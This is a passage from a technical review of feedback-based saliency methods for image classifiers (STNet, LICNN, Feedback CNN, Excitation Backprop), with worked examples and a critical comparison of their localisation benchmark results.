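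STNet has an advantage over Feedback CNN in that its map never includes neurons that output 0 in the original network, because they contribute nothing and cannot win. However, it still produces a map when the target class is absent. If the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones, the additions never reach ε and the limit ends up at the largest contribution. The input with that contribution then receives the whole signal, even if the contribution is small.

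### Sparsity and tuned settings

Biparva and Tsotsos found that, on average, less than 0.3% of the top-down structure was active. For scale, 0.3% of VGG-16's roughly 13 million hidden neurons is about 40,000. STNet's box errors were still slightly lower than the best earlier result for each of the three networks. They infer that the sparse signal makes the backward pass faster, but they report no running times, and sorting and grouping inputs at each active neuron adds computation.

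To make a map, STNet stops at a chosen layer, adds up the signals of all channels at each position and sets values below the map's mean to zero. It draws the tightest box around the remaining positions and widens it to allow for the area of the image that each one covers. Biparva and Tsotsos tuned five settings for AlexNet and VGG-16 and four for GoogLeNet, using 1,000 held-out images from the ImageNet validation set:

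| Setting | AlexNet | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that supplies the map | first pooling layer | third pooling layer | second pooling layer |
| Offset in fully connected layers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Offset where the grid meets the fully connected layers | 3 | 0 | none |
| α in convolutional layers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cut-off for the map | mean | mean | mean |

Max-pooling and ReLU layers pass the signal down as in Excitation Backprop. In GoogLeNet's average-pooling layers, STNet sends the whole signal to the strongest input, although the forward pass used all the inputs equally. STNet skips grouping in GoogLeNet's many 1 by 1 convolutions, which combine channels at a single position, because keeping all the inputs that survived pruning worked better in cross-validation. Biparva's public PyTorch code for AlexNet uses different trained weights and has a box error 4.4 percentage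 points higher than the paper's.

The 1,000 tuning images are only 2% of the validation set, so their reuse in the final test can hardly have changed the result. A bigger concern is that the search selected the settings that gave the best boxes. If a classifier relies on both an object and its surroundings, this tuning favours settings that hide the surroundings.

### Maps without grouping

Biparva and Tsotsos then switched grouping off throughout the network. In the fully connected layers, they kept only the largest contribution at each neuron. The maps of VGG-16 became much less focused and often spread over the background. They concluded that the classifier relies heavily on features from across the image, and that grouping is needed to deal with this "context noise".

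The background is noise for localisation, but the inputs that survive pruning make large contributions to active neurons, including the largest contribution in the worked example. If such inputs lie all over the image, the spread-out map may be more faithful, and grouping makes the map neater by leaving out evidence that the network used. The experiment used selected images and changed two things at once, so it cannot show how much grouping alone affects the spread.

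### Under-selection and over-selection

STNet fails in two main ways. In under-selection, it keeps too few connections, so the box misses part of the object. Biparva and Tsotsos attribute under-selection to poor learned features or unsuitable settings. In over-selection, STNet keeps too many connections, and the box becomes too large.

Over-selection can happen when an image contains several objects of the target class. If two dogs of equal size stand side by side, a box around both has at least twice the area of a box around either one. Its overlap with each dog's box is therefore at most half, so it counts as an error. The map itself may be right, since both dogs are evidence for "dog", in which case the error comes from drawing one box around everything.

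The other cause is an object that appears with the target so often in the training images that the classifier has learned to treat it as evidence of the target. Biparva and Tsotsos call this a correlated accompanying object. The faucet that Excitation Backprop highlighted for "sink" is an example. If STNet keeps connections to both objects, its box encloses both.

To make these objects visible, they kept grouping on in VGG-16's convolutional layers but allowed only one winner at each fully connected neuron. In the images they show, the map then peaked on the accompanying object, outside the true bounding box, so the strongest single path down from the class led to the wrong object.

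The strongest path may still account for little of the evidence. For example, the largest of thousands of inputs could supply only 2% of the positive total, while hundreds of smaller ones respond to the object. Biparva and Tsotsos do not report the winning input's share of that total or how often the peak moved to another object across the whole dataset.

### Faults in the method and shortcuts in the classifier

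Biparva and Tsotsos blame both kinds of over-selection on what the classifier learned. Tests that do not involve STNet make this plausible for accompanying objects. In 2020, *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* described a classifier that had learned "skateboard" from photographs of people with skateboards. Its class activation map for "skateboard" highlighted the person instead, and the classifier failed to recognise a skateboard when no person was present. The map had therefore correctly shown that the classifier relied on people to recognise skateboards.

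*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested the reverse case with real photographs that contain a feature associated with a class but not the object. Classifiers consistently assigned these photographs to the class. The effect was especially strong for "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala". The features came from one classifier but also misled other leading ones, which suggests that the problem comes mainly from the training images. Training on a larger version of ImageNet reduced the problem, although "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected.

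The dependence varies a lot between classes. *Corner Cases* (2025) painted the objects out of ImageNet images and tested ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, on the results. The network still often predicted the right label for some classes, but its accuracy was low for others, including Chihuahuas and box turtles. If the older networks depend on background in similar ways, an STNet map for "Chihuahua" that peaks away from the dog is more likely to come from a fault in the method than a similar map for "hummingbird". Painting an object out can leave traces of it, but real photographs without the object avoid this problem.

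Another way to separate the two explanations is to change the classifier and keep the backward rule. Biparva did this in his thesis with handwritten digits placed at random positions in larger images. After an ordinary forward pass, STNet's signal strengthened the selected neurons in a second forward pass. Training improved the answers of both passes. For LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, classification accuracy rose from 94.0% to 97.5% and the share of correct boxes from 96.4% to 99.1%. The network also became more robust to noise in the background.

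The better boxes suggest that some of the original errors came from the learned features. But the network had trained with STNet's signal and may just have adapted to STNet's rule. A fair comparison would give the original network the same amount of extra training. For a single ImageNet photograph, a more direct test would be to cover the accompanying object, as proposed for the faucet.

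## LICNN: suppressing weak neighbours in each layer

LICNN, named for lateral inhibition, switches off positions in a layer that support the target class much less than their neighbours do. STNet also uses position, but it groups the inputs of one neuron at a time, whereas LICNN compares neighbours across a whole layer. Cao, Huang and colleagues applied the method to a trained VGG-16 in *Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention and Saliency Detection* (2018).

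### Lateral inhibition

Lateral inhibition occurs in a nervous system when active neurons dampen the responses of their neighbours. Ernst Mach inferred it in 1865 from an illusion that appears where two even grey bands meet. Along the border, the darker band looks darker and the lighter band looks lighter. Haldan Hartline later measured the effect in the eye of the horseshoe crab, where a receptor responded more strongly when the receptors around it were in the dark.

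*Bio-Inspired Low-Light Image Enhancement with Large Kernel Convolution and Attention* gives a simple formula that subtracts a weighted sum of the neighbours' signals from each receptor's signal. Suppose a row of receptors has signals of 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20, and each subtracts a fifth of the signal on either side. The second and fifth receptors respond with 6 and 12. The third and fourth, at the border, respond with 4 and 14, so the edge stands out.

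Earlier artificial networks mostly used lateral inhibition in the forward pass, where neurons compete by how strongly they respond. Cao and colleagues moved it to the backward pass, where neurons compete by how much they support the target class. They drew on a theory by Wyatte and colleagues. Jaswal (2013), in *The process of feature binding*, summarises it as the claim that inhibition and top-down feedback are together enough to explain how the brain recognises objects.

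### The algorithm

LICNN makes a map in five steps:

1. Run the image forwards, then run one backward pass from the target class to get the contribution weight of every neuron in the ReLU layers.
2. In each ReLU layer, take the largest contribution weight across the channels at each position. Scale the resulting grid so that the squares of its values sum to one.
3. Compute an inhibition value for each position from the 7 by 7 zone around it. Block the position if this value is at least as large as its own weight.
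4. Set every channel at the blocked positions to zero, and run the forward and backward passes again.
5. Add up the channels in each layer, enlarge all the grids to the size of the image, add them together and normalise the result.

The inhibition value is

I = a e^(−m) + b Σ d e^(−d) max(0, x′ − x)

Here x is the weight at the position, m is the mean weight in the zone, x′ is a neighbour's weight, and d is the distance to that neighbour divided by 7. The first part, the average term, is smaller where the surrounding weights are high, so it should protect positions inside a strong area. The second part, the difference term, counts only neighbours with larger weights. Cao and colleagues chose a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and the size of the zone by intuition.

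A row of eight positions can illustrate the rule. It has a peak in positions 2 to 4 and noise elsewhere, and the zone covers three neighbours on each side:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Inhibition value | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Outcome | block | keep | keep | keep | block | block | block | keep |

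At position 5, the mean of the zone is 0.31, so the average term is 0.1 × e^(−0.31) = 0.07. The three larger neighbours are one, two and three steps away, and d e^(−d) is 0.12, 0.21 and 0.28 at those distances. The difference term is 0.9 × (0.12 × 0.3 + 0.21 × 0.4 + 0.28 × 0.3), or about 0.19. The total exceeds 0.2, so the algorithm blocks the position. Position 8 has the same weight but no larger neighbour within three steps, so the algorithm keeps it. The rule removes noise near a peak much more readily than noise far from one.

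In a two-dimensional grid, each position has 48 neighbours instead of six, and the difference term is about ten times as strong. The algorithm then blocks any position whose neighbours all exceed it by a tenth of its value.

With the settings Cao and colleagues use, the farthest neighbours in the zone inhibit most. The factor d e^(−d) rises until d reaches 1, and the corner of the zone is only at d = 0.61, so the factor grows from 0.12 for an adjacent position to 0.33 at the corner. This differs from their description of the factor as an inverted "Mexican hat", in which the nearest and farthest neighbours inhibit least. In VGG-16's layers with a 14 by 14 grid, the zone spans half the width of the image, so strong evidence can remove weaker evidence well away from it.

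The published formula also has a scale problem. VGG-16's first layers have 50,176 positions. If the squares of the weights sum to one, the mean of a 7 by 7 zone cannot exceed 1/7, so the average term is at least 0.087. At most 133 positions can have a weight that large, so the formula, taken literally, would block almost the entire layer. *Reproduction of Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention and Saliency* (Marcinek, 2020) scales the inhibition values too, so that their squares also sum to one. This makes the two sets of numbers comparable and changes none of the outcomes in the row above. However, if the weights are non-negative, the average term still varies by only about 13% across a grid, so it does little to protect strong areas.

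Another gap is whether the backward pass starts before or after the softmax. Marcinek starts after it because the maps then focused better on the target class. A likely reason is that the derivative of a class's probability p is

p × (derivative of its score − average derivative of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities).

The bracket subtracts whatever supports the competing classes, much as the contrastive map does in Excitation Backprop.

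LICNN needs two forward and two backward passes per map, far fewer than the 2015 Feedback CNN. But its selection is cruder, because it keeps or blocks all channels at a position together. If two neurons at a position have contribution weights of 0.4 and −0.9, LICNN may keep the position because of the first, which leaves the second active even though it counts against the class. The second forward pass also runs through an altered network, so LICNN is open to the same objection as Feedback CNN.

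### Class support and conspicuousness

The last step adds up either the contribution weights from the second backward pass or the neurons' outputs from the second forward pass. Adding up the weights gives a gradient-based map, which shows what supports the target class. Adding up the outputs gives a response-based map, which shows what activates the network most strongly among the surviving positions.

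Suppose a dog's bright collar produces an output of 6 with a contribution weight of 0.1, while its ear produces an output of 1 with a contribution weight of 0.8. The response-based map is highest on the collar, and the gradient-based map is highest on the ear. The target class affects the response-based map only by influencing which positions are blocked.

Cao and colleagues use gradient-based maps to find a named object, and these maps scored higher than Excitation Backprop in the pointing game. They use response-based maps for salient object detection, the task of outlining whatever stands out in a picture when no class name is given. They make a response-based map for each of the five highest-scoring classes and add the maps together. The network was trained only on image labels, without object outlines.

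Cao and colleagues argue that this works even for objects outside the classifier's 1,000 classes, because different objects share parts. *Weakly Supervised Salient Object Detection Using Image Labels* (2018) offers some support, reporting that class activation maps also located objects of unknown categories well. But Marcinek found that LICNN failed to highlight people who were clearly in the foreground. ImageNet has no class for people, so the network may have learned few of their features.

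### Salient-object results

Cao and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with hand-drawn masks of the salient objects: ECSSD (1,000 images), HKU-IS (4,447), PASCAL-S (850) and DUT-OMRON (5,168). The first measure, the maximum F-measure, combines precision, the share of marked pixels that lie on the object, with recall, the share of the object's pixels that are marked, at the threshold that gives the highest score. The second, the mean absolute error, is the average difference per pixel between the map and the mask, on a scale from 0 to 1.

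Before scoring, Cao and colleagues refined the maps with a technique from *Saliency Optimization from Robust Background Detection* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2014) that makes neighbouring regions of similar colour more alike. The table gives the F-measure first and the error second. DRFI had the best F-measure of the five traditional methods compared. LEGS, MC and MDF are deep networks trained on masks.

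| Method | ECSSD | HKU-IS | PASCAL-S | DUT-OMRON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients without inhibition | 0.477 / 0.396 | 0.510 / 0.377 | 0.460 / 0.395 | 0.360 / 0.347 |
| Averaging and a threshold instead of inhibition | 0.748 / 0.302 | 0.759 / 0.289 | 0.681 / 0.322 | 0.534 / 0.378 |
| LICNN without refinement | 0.805 / 0.180 | 0.798 / 0.161 | 0.710 / 0.212 | 0.613 / 0.154 |
| LICNN with refinement | 0.831 / 0.129 | 0.841 / 0.101 | 0.755 / 0.162 | 0.677 / 0.138 |
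| DRFI | 0.782 / 0.170 | 0.776 / 0.167 | 0.690 / 0.210 | 0.664 / 0.150 |
| LEGS | 0.827 / 0.137 | 0.770 / 0.118 | 0.752 / 0.170 | 0.669 / 0.133 |
| MC | 0.837 / 0.100 | 0.798 / 0.102 | 0.740 / 0.145 | 0.703 / 0.088 |
| MDF | 0.847 / 0.106 | 0.861 / 0.076 | 0.764 / 0.146 | 0.694 / 0.092 |

LICNN came close to the networks trained on masks, a strong result for a method that used only image labels. Cao and colleagues describe it as much better than LEGS, but that is true only on HKU-IS. On the other three datasets, the two methods' F-measures differ by less than 0.01.

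The second row is the most informative for judging the inhibition formula, because there Cao and colleagues replaced the formula with a plain averaging filter and blocked positions below the mean. On every dataset, this simpler method accounts for more than half of the rise in F-measure between the first row and the finished method. They do not state whether the first two rows include the refinement, but the proportion is even higher if the comparison uses unrefined LICNN instead of the finished method. Much of the gain therefore comes from smoothing and thresholding in general.

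Inhibition has a clearer advantage in mean absolute error, where averaging helps less and worsens the result on DUT-OMRON. Faint noise below the best threshold doesn't affect the F-measure, but it adds to the mean absolute error at every pixel where it appears. This suggests that the inhibition formula is especially good at clearing the background.

Newer detectors trained on masks do far better. *MIMONet* (2026) lists several from 2019 to 2021 with maximum F-measures between 0.939 and 0.951 on ECSSD, and *A Cascaded Information Interaction Network for Precise Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an F-measure of 0.952 and an error of 0.028. Researchers still use attention maps when they have no masks, but mainly as a starting point. For example, *Split-Fuse-Transport* (Ramzan, Zia and colleagues, 2025) starts from class activation maps, groups similar pixels into rough masks and trains a separate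 network on those masks.

### Shape assumptions and faithfulness

Objects are usually connected regions with an even surface, so a rule that favours such regions will usually bring a map closer to a hand-drawn mask. It does not follow that the map describes the classifier better. The refinement step shows the difference most clearly because it never consults the classifier. Zhu and colleagues divide the picture into small regions and choose a value s between 0 and 1 for each by minimising

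Σ B s² + Σ F (s − 1)² + Σ W (s − s′)²

F and B are the evidence that a region belongs to the foreground and the background, respectively. The last sum runs over pairs of adjacent regions with values s and s′, and W is larger when the two regions have similar colours. Cao and colleagues use the LICNN map for F and derive B from the map's weak areas.

Suppose a dog's head has F = 0.8 and B = 0.2, and its body has F = 0.2 and B = 0.8. Without the last sum, the values are 0.8 for the head and 0.2 for the body. If the two have similar colours and W is 1, the values become 0.6 and 0.4. If the colours are very different, W falls to about 0.1, and the values are 0.75 and 0.25. With similar colours, the body's value doubles only because its colour matches the head's. The map then covers the dog better, but if the classifier relied on the head, the original values were more faithful.

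This step raised the F-measure on all four datasets and cut the error on HKU-IS from 0.161 to 0.101. Zhu and colleagues found that several very different starting maps reached similar accuracy after optimisation with their full method, which includes a separate measure of the background. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that the starting map was good.

Assumptions about shape can also make localisation worse. Ramzan and colleagues point out that k-means, a common way to group pixels, favours compact, roughly round groups. It works well for clear sky or pavement, but it breaks up ring-shaped wheels and curved flower petals or merges them with the background.

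The inhibition formula also favours concentrated evidence over weak evidence spread around it, though this preference is milder and does not require a round or connected shape. In Marcinek's example with a golden retriever and a taxi, the network's top five answers were taxi, school bus, minivan, minibus and pickup, yet the combined map marked the dog's head strongly and the taxi only weakly. Marcinek suggests that inhibition keeps tight clusters of strong signals and suppresses diffuse ones. Using response-based maps probably contributed, since a dog's head can excite many neurons without supporting "taxi". The map is reasonable for salient object detection, but it explains poorly why the network answered "taxi".

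One argument for smoothing is that raw gradient maps contain a lot of noise, some of which depends on accidents of training. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) studied a method that averages the gradient over many copies of an image with random noise added. The averaged maps were more alike between networks trained on different data, but stronger noise moved them further from the original gradient map. Ye and Farnia conclude that stability matters more for finding general patterns in the data, while closeness to the original map matters more for explaining why one network made a mistake. LICNN smooths across positions instead of noisy copies, but its users face a similar choice between stability and closeness to the original map.

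A tidy map can still be right. Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, built a fixed form of lateral inhibition, based on the rules of Conway's Game of Life, into networks before training them on handwritten digits. The gradient maps of both a convolutional and a fully connected network then concentrated on the digit. To check them, Cohen and Gilmore replaced pixels with random noise, either on the digit or on an equally large part of the background:

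| Network | Accuracy with noise on the digit | Accuracy with noise on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with inhibition | 60.5% | 96.3% |
| Convolutional, without inhibition | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| Fully connected, with inhibition | 85.3% | 79.8% |

The convolutional network with inhibition relied on the digit, as its maps indicated. The fully connected network relied more on the background, so its equally tidy maps were misleading. That network's gradient reached the image entirely through the inhibition rule, which was most sensitive near the strokes of the digit regardless of what the network had learned.

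## How well the maps locate objects, compared across methods

The papers on the five feedback methods all report better localisation than earlier work, but they used different networks, settings and ways of scoring a map. Most of their results come from two tests: the pointing game, which uses only a map's highest point, and box error, which depends on how much of the object the map covers.

### The pointing game on PASCAL VOC and COCO

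Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game to test whether a map can pick out one object in a crowded picture. They used the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and 40,137 validation images of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes. The test has four steps:

1. Start with a network trained on ImageNet and retrain only its output layer on the new classes.
2. For each class that appears in an image, make a map with that class as the target. The network's own prediction plays no part.
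3. Find the map's highest point and count a hit if it falls on any object of the class. VOC supplies boxes around the objects, and COCO supplies exact outlines.
4. Work out the hit rate for each class and average the rates, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

They also added a 15-pixel margin around each object, because CAM's maps are only 7 cells across the shorter side of the image. That side is 224 pixels long, so each cell is 32 pixels across, and a map can peak in the right cell yet miss a small object. The margin makes the test easier for every method when objects are small. For example, it turns a 60-pixel square into a 90-pixel square, which has 2.25 times the area.

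The tables list accuracy first on all images, then on a difficult subset where the targets are smaller and share the picture with another class. The subset is reported separately because pictures with one large object make the test easy. CNN-S is an improved version of AlexNet. The scores for LICNN and Feedback CNN come from the papers that introduced them.

| VOC 2007 (%) | CNN-S | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
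|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 / 42.6 | 69.5 / 42.6 | 69.5 / 42.6 |
| Gradient map | 78.6 / 59.8 | 76.0 / 56.8 | 79.3 / 61.4 |
| Deconvolution (improved) | 73.1 / 45.9 | 75.5 / 52.8 | 74.3 / 49.4 |
| Relevance propagation | 68.1 / 41.3 | – | 72.8 / 50.2 |
| CAM | – | – | 80.8 / 61.9 |
| Plain Excitation Backprop | 73.7 / 52.9 | 76.9 / 55.1 | 79.3 / 60.4 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 78.7 / 61.7 | 80.0 / 66.8 | 85.1 / 72.3 |
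| LICNN | – | 85.3 / 70.0 | 87.9 / 75.7 |
| Feedback CNN (2018) | – | 86.5 / – | – |

| COCO (%) | CNN-S | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 27.7 / 19.4 | 27.7 / 19.4 | 27.7 / 19.4 |
| Gradient map | 38.7 / 30.1 | 37.1 / 30.7 | 42.6 / 36.3 |
| Deconvolution (improved) | 36.4 / 28.4 | 38.6 / 30.8 | 35.7 / 27.9 |
| Relevance propagation | 32.5 / 24.0 | – | 40.2 / 32.7 |
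| CAM | – | – | 41.6 / 35.0 |
| Plain Excitation Backprop | 35.0 / 27.7 | 39.5 / 32.5 | 43.6 / 37.1 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 43.0 / 37.0 | 49.6 / 44.2 | 53.8 / 48.3 |

On the full VOC set, pointing at the centre scores 69.5%, slightly more than relevance propagation on CNN-S. The difficult subset and COCO separate the methods better. Relevance propagation has no score for VGG-16 because the available software could take 30 seconds per map, and COCO alone needs about 116,000 maps.

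Contrastive Excitation Backprop beat every other method in the 2016 comparison on all three networks. On the difficult VOC images, its lead over the gradient map was 1.9 points with CNN-S, 10.0 with VGG-16, and 10.9 with GoogLeNet. Plain Excitation Backprop did worse than the gradient map on those images with all three networks.

The last two rows of the VOC table are harder to compare with the rest. For LICNN, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned their own VGG-16, but the scores they list for other methods are within 0.1 points of those reported by Zhang and colleagues, so they probably copied those scores. For Feedback CNN, Cao and colleagues list the same published scores but counted a hit only when the point fell inside the true box, with no margin. This made the test harder for their own method, so the missing margin cannot explain its lead of 6.5 points over contrastive Excitation Backprop,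 though a difference in fine-tuning could.

### Box error on ImageNet

In 2015, Cao and colleagues used a different test for the first Feedback CNN, with about 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each method uses the correct label to make a map, then converts the map into a single box, which must overlap the true box by more than half to count as correct. Most of these images have one dominant object, so the score depends more on covering the whole object than on distinguishing between two objects.

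The papers draw the box in different ways:

- For the 2015 Feedback CNN, Cao and colleagues drew the box around 95% of the map's total.
- Zhang and colleagues kept every position above a multiple of the map's mean. They chose the best multiple for each method on held-out images.
- For STNet, Biparva and Tsotsos kept positions above the mean and then padded the box.
- For the 2018 Feedback CNN, Cao and colleagues drew a box around 99% of the total, cropped the image to that box and ran the method again on the crop.

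These choices can decide whether the same map passes or fails. Suppose an object fills positions 3 to 6 in a strip of twelve. The map has values of 6, 9, 8 and 5 on the object, a stray 2 at position 12 and zeros elsewhere. The values on the object add up to 28 of the total 30, or 93%, so the stray value must be included to meet the 95% rule. The box then runs from position 3 to 12, and its overlap with the object is 4 out of 10, which counts as an error. A threshold at the mean, 2.5, removes the stray value, and the box fits the object exactly.

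| Box error (%) | AlexNet | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Box rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, 2015 test | – | – | 44.6 | 95% of total |
| Gradient map, 2016 test | – | – | 41.6 | tuned threshold |
| Deconvolution (improved) | – | – | 41.6 | tuned threshold |
| CAM | – | – | 48.1 | tuned threshold |
| Relevance propagation | – | – | 57.8 | tuned threshold |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | – | – | 57.0 | tuned threshold |
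| Plain Excitation Backprop | – | – | 38.7 | tuned threshold |
| Feedback CNN (2015) | 49.6 | 40.2 | 38.8 | 95% of total |
| STNet | 40.3 | 40.1 | 38.6 | mean, then padding |
| Feedback CNN (2018) | – | 36.5 | – | 99% of total, twice |
| Network trained on boxes | – | 34.3 | – | direct prediction |

The two gradient rows use the same GoogLeNet, but the one with a tuned threshold scores 3 points better than the one with the 95% rule. Feedback CNN, which used the 95% rule, beat the gradient map by 5.8 points under the same rule and by 2.8 points when the gradient map's threshold was tuned. The size of its advantage is uncertain because tuning might have helped Feedback CNN too.

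The differences among the three best GoogLeNet scores are too small to show that one method is better. A difference of 0.1 points is about 50 images out of 50,000, and each score has a sampling error of about 0.2 points. STNet only ties with the earlier methods on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, even with tuned settings and padded boxes, although Biparva and Tsotsos present it as better. They cropped a square from the centre of each image, which removes a quarter of a 500 by 375 image, whereas Zhang and colleagues resized the whole image to a square.

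STNet's result is more impressive on AlexNet, where its error is 9.3 points lower than Feedback CNN's. Biparva's public code gives a higher error, which would reduce the lead to about 5 points. That is still a clear gain, but padding may account for some of it.

The 2018 Feedback CNN has an error of 36.5%, the lowest of any method without box training and only 2.2 points above that of a network trained on boxes. Cao and colleagues compare this with 38.7% for plain Excitation Backprop and describe the set-up as the same. However, Feedback CNN used VGG-16 and ran a second time on an enlarged crop, while Excitation Backprop used GoogLeNet and ran once. The 2015 Feedback CNN on VGG-16 is a better comparison. Its error was 40.2%, or 3.7 points higher, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new algorithms and how much from the crop. Running plain Excitation Backprop a second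 time on an enlarged crop would help to answer this.

A second comparison in the 2018 paper uses predicted labels, counting an image as correct if one of the network's five guesses has both the right class and a good box. On VGG-16 without extra crops for classification, Feedback CNN had an error of 42.8%, compared with 45.1% for CAM. Its classifier was worse than CAM's, missing the right class in 15.7% of images compared with 12.2%, so the better result must come from the boxes.

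The same comparison suggests that the table's 48.1% error for CAM is too high. With predicted labels, CAM had an error of 43.0% on a modified GoogLeNet. Supplying the correct label can only make the task easier, so CAM's box error in that set-up is at most 43.0%. The retrained network and Zhou and colleagues' box rule, which ignores stray points outside the largest patch, may both have lowered the error.

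Relevance propagation and plain Excitation Backprop differ by 19 points, even though *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) confirms that Excitation Backprop is relevance propagation with the positive-only rule. The difference must come from the settings, such as how the rule treats negative contributions and the layer at which the map stops, so the table cannot show that one family of methods is better than the other.

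Contrastive Excitation Backprop led the pointing game in 2016 but has one of the highest box errors. Its best threshold was zero, so each box enclosed everything the map marked, but 57.0% of the boxes failed. The method's contrastive subtraction usually leaves only an object's most distinctive part, so the map can point to the object but the box is too small.

### Re-evaluation with common code

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) removed many of these differences by running the methods with one library, TorchRay. They converted the networks of Zhang and colleagues to the new software and repeated the pointing game. They also added ResNet-50 and three newer methods, which were Grad-CAM, RISE and their own extremal perturbations. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the class score changes. The extremal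 perturbations method searches for the region of a given size that best preserves the class score when the rest of the image is blurred.

| Pointing game (%) | VGG-16, VOC | VGG-16, COCO | ResNet-50, VOC | ResNet-50, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 |
| Gradient map | 76.3 / 56.9 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 72.3 / 56.8 | 35.0 / 29.4 |
| Deconvolution | 67.5 / 44.2 | 30.7 / 23.0 | 68.6 / 44.7 | 30.0 / 21.9 |
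| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 / 53.0 | 39.1 / 31.4 | 77.2 / 59.4 | 42.1 / 35.3 |
| Plain Excitation Backprop | 77.1 / 56.6 | 39.8 / 32.8 | 84.4 / 70.8 | 49.6 / 43.9 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 79.9 / 66.5 | 49.7 / 44.3 | 90.7 / 82.1 | 58.5 / 53.6 |
| RISE | 86.9 / 75.1 | 50.8 / 45.3 | 86.4 / 78.8 | 54.7 / 50.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 / 74.0 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 57.3 / 52.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 / 76.1 | 51.5 / 45.9 | 88.9 / 78.7 | 56.5 / 51.5 |

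The contrastive scores on VGG-16 are within 0.3 points of those from 2016, so the original calculation was sound. Zhang and colleagues evidently used "improved deconvolution" to mean guided backpropagation, since their scores for it on VOC with VGG-16, 75.5% and 52.8%, are close to those of guided backpropagation in the table and far from those of ordinary deconvolution.

Neither the LICNN paper nor the 2018 Feedback CNN paper compared its method with Grad-CAM, which had appeared in 2016. On VOC with VGG-16, Grad-CAM beats LICNN by 1.3 points overall and by 4 points on the difficult subset, so LICNN's claim to be the best no longer holds. Grad-CAM also needs only one backward pass, and it matches Feedback CNN's 86.5%. The centre baseline is almost the same as in 2016, which suggests that TorchRay uses the same 15-pixel margin. If so, Feedback CNN reached its score under a stricter rule and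 may still have a small advantage.

Contrastive Excitation Backprop does much better on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, it roughly ties with Grad-CAM on VOC and has the highest score on COCO. Its accuracy on the difficult VOC images is 15.6 points higher than on VGG-16, while the gradient map's accuracy hardly changes. The ranking of methods on one network is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another.

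How the images are prepared affects the results even when the code is the same. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) repeated TorchRay's VOC test after resizing the images, and most methods improved, the weaker ones often substantially. Some of the gap between weak and strong methods thus depends on image size. *There and Back Again* (2020) reduced such problems by keeping TorchRay's evaluation and its method of averaging over classes.

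Access to the network's hidden neurons did not guarantee a better map. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) tested a method that covers parts of the image and uses only the network's final output. With VGG-16, one version of the method led on VOC and two versions led on COCO. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats this finding.

### The energy-based pointing game

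Scoring a map by its single highest point is unreliable, because one stray value can turn a hit into a miss. The energy-based pointing game instead measures the share of the map's total value that falls inside the true region. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) attributes this measure to the 2020 paper on Score-CAM, but Cao and colleagues had already used it for Feedback CNN's summed maps in 2018.

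The share of a map's total that falls on the object depends heavily on the object's size, because even a uniform map has half its total on an object that fills half the picture. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore also divide the share by the fraction of the picture the object covers, and call the result lift. A map with 60% of its total on the object has a lift of 6 if the object covers 10% of the picture, but only 1.2 if it covers half.

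They compared their method with eight other activation-map methods on 1,401 images from PASCAL VOC 2012, using EfficientNet-B0, a newer convolutional network. SVD-Fusion CAM replaces Grad-CAM's averaged gradients with their dominant spatial pattern and combines a fine layer with a coarse one. In the table, overlap is measured between the true box and the part of the map above half the map's maximum.

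| Method | Share of map on object (median) | Pointing game | Overlap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 78.3% | 94.7% | 26.1% |
| HiResCAM | 73.0% | 91.4% | 34.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 89.0% | 37.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 64.5% | 88.2% | 42.8% |
| LayerCAM | 60.9% | 84.8% | 39.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | 49.4% | 55.5% | 17.1% |

These results also show the trade-off between pointing to an object and covering all of it. SVD-Fusion CAM is best on the first two measures but worse than most methods on overlap. Grad-CAM++, whose maps are more diffuse, has the best overlap. The objects cover 44% of the image on average, so a broad map overlaps them well. For objects that cover less than a tenth of the image, SVD-Fusion CAM also has the best overlap.

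These pointing scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used the predicted class as the target and dropped images in which that class had no box. They also tuned the layers of their own method on separate training images but ran every other method on the deepest layer, although LayerCAM was designed to use shallower layers too. One strength of their analysis over the older papers is that they tested the differences between methods statistically on the same images.

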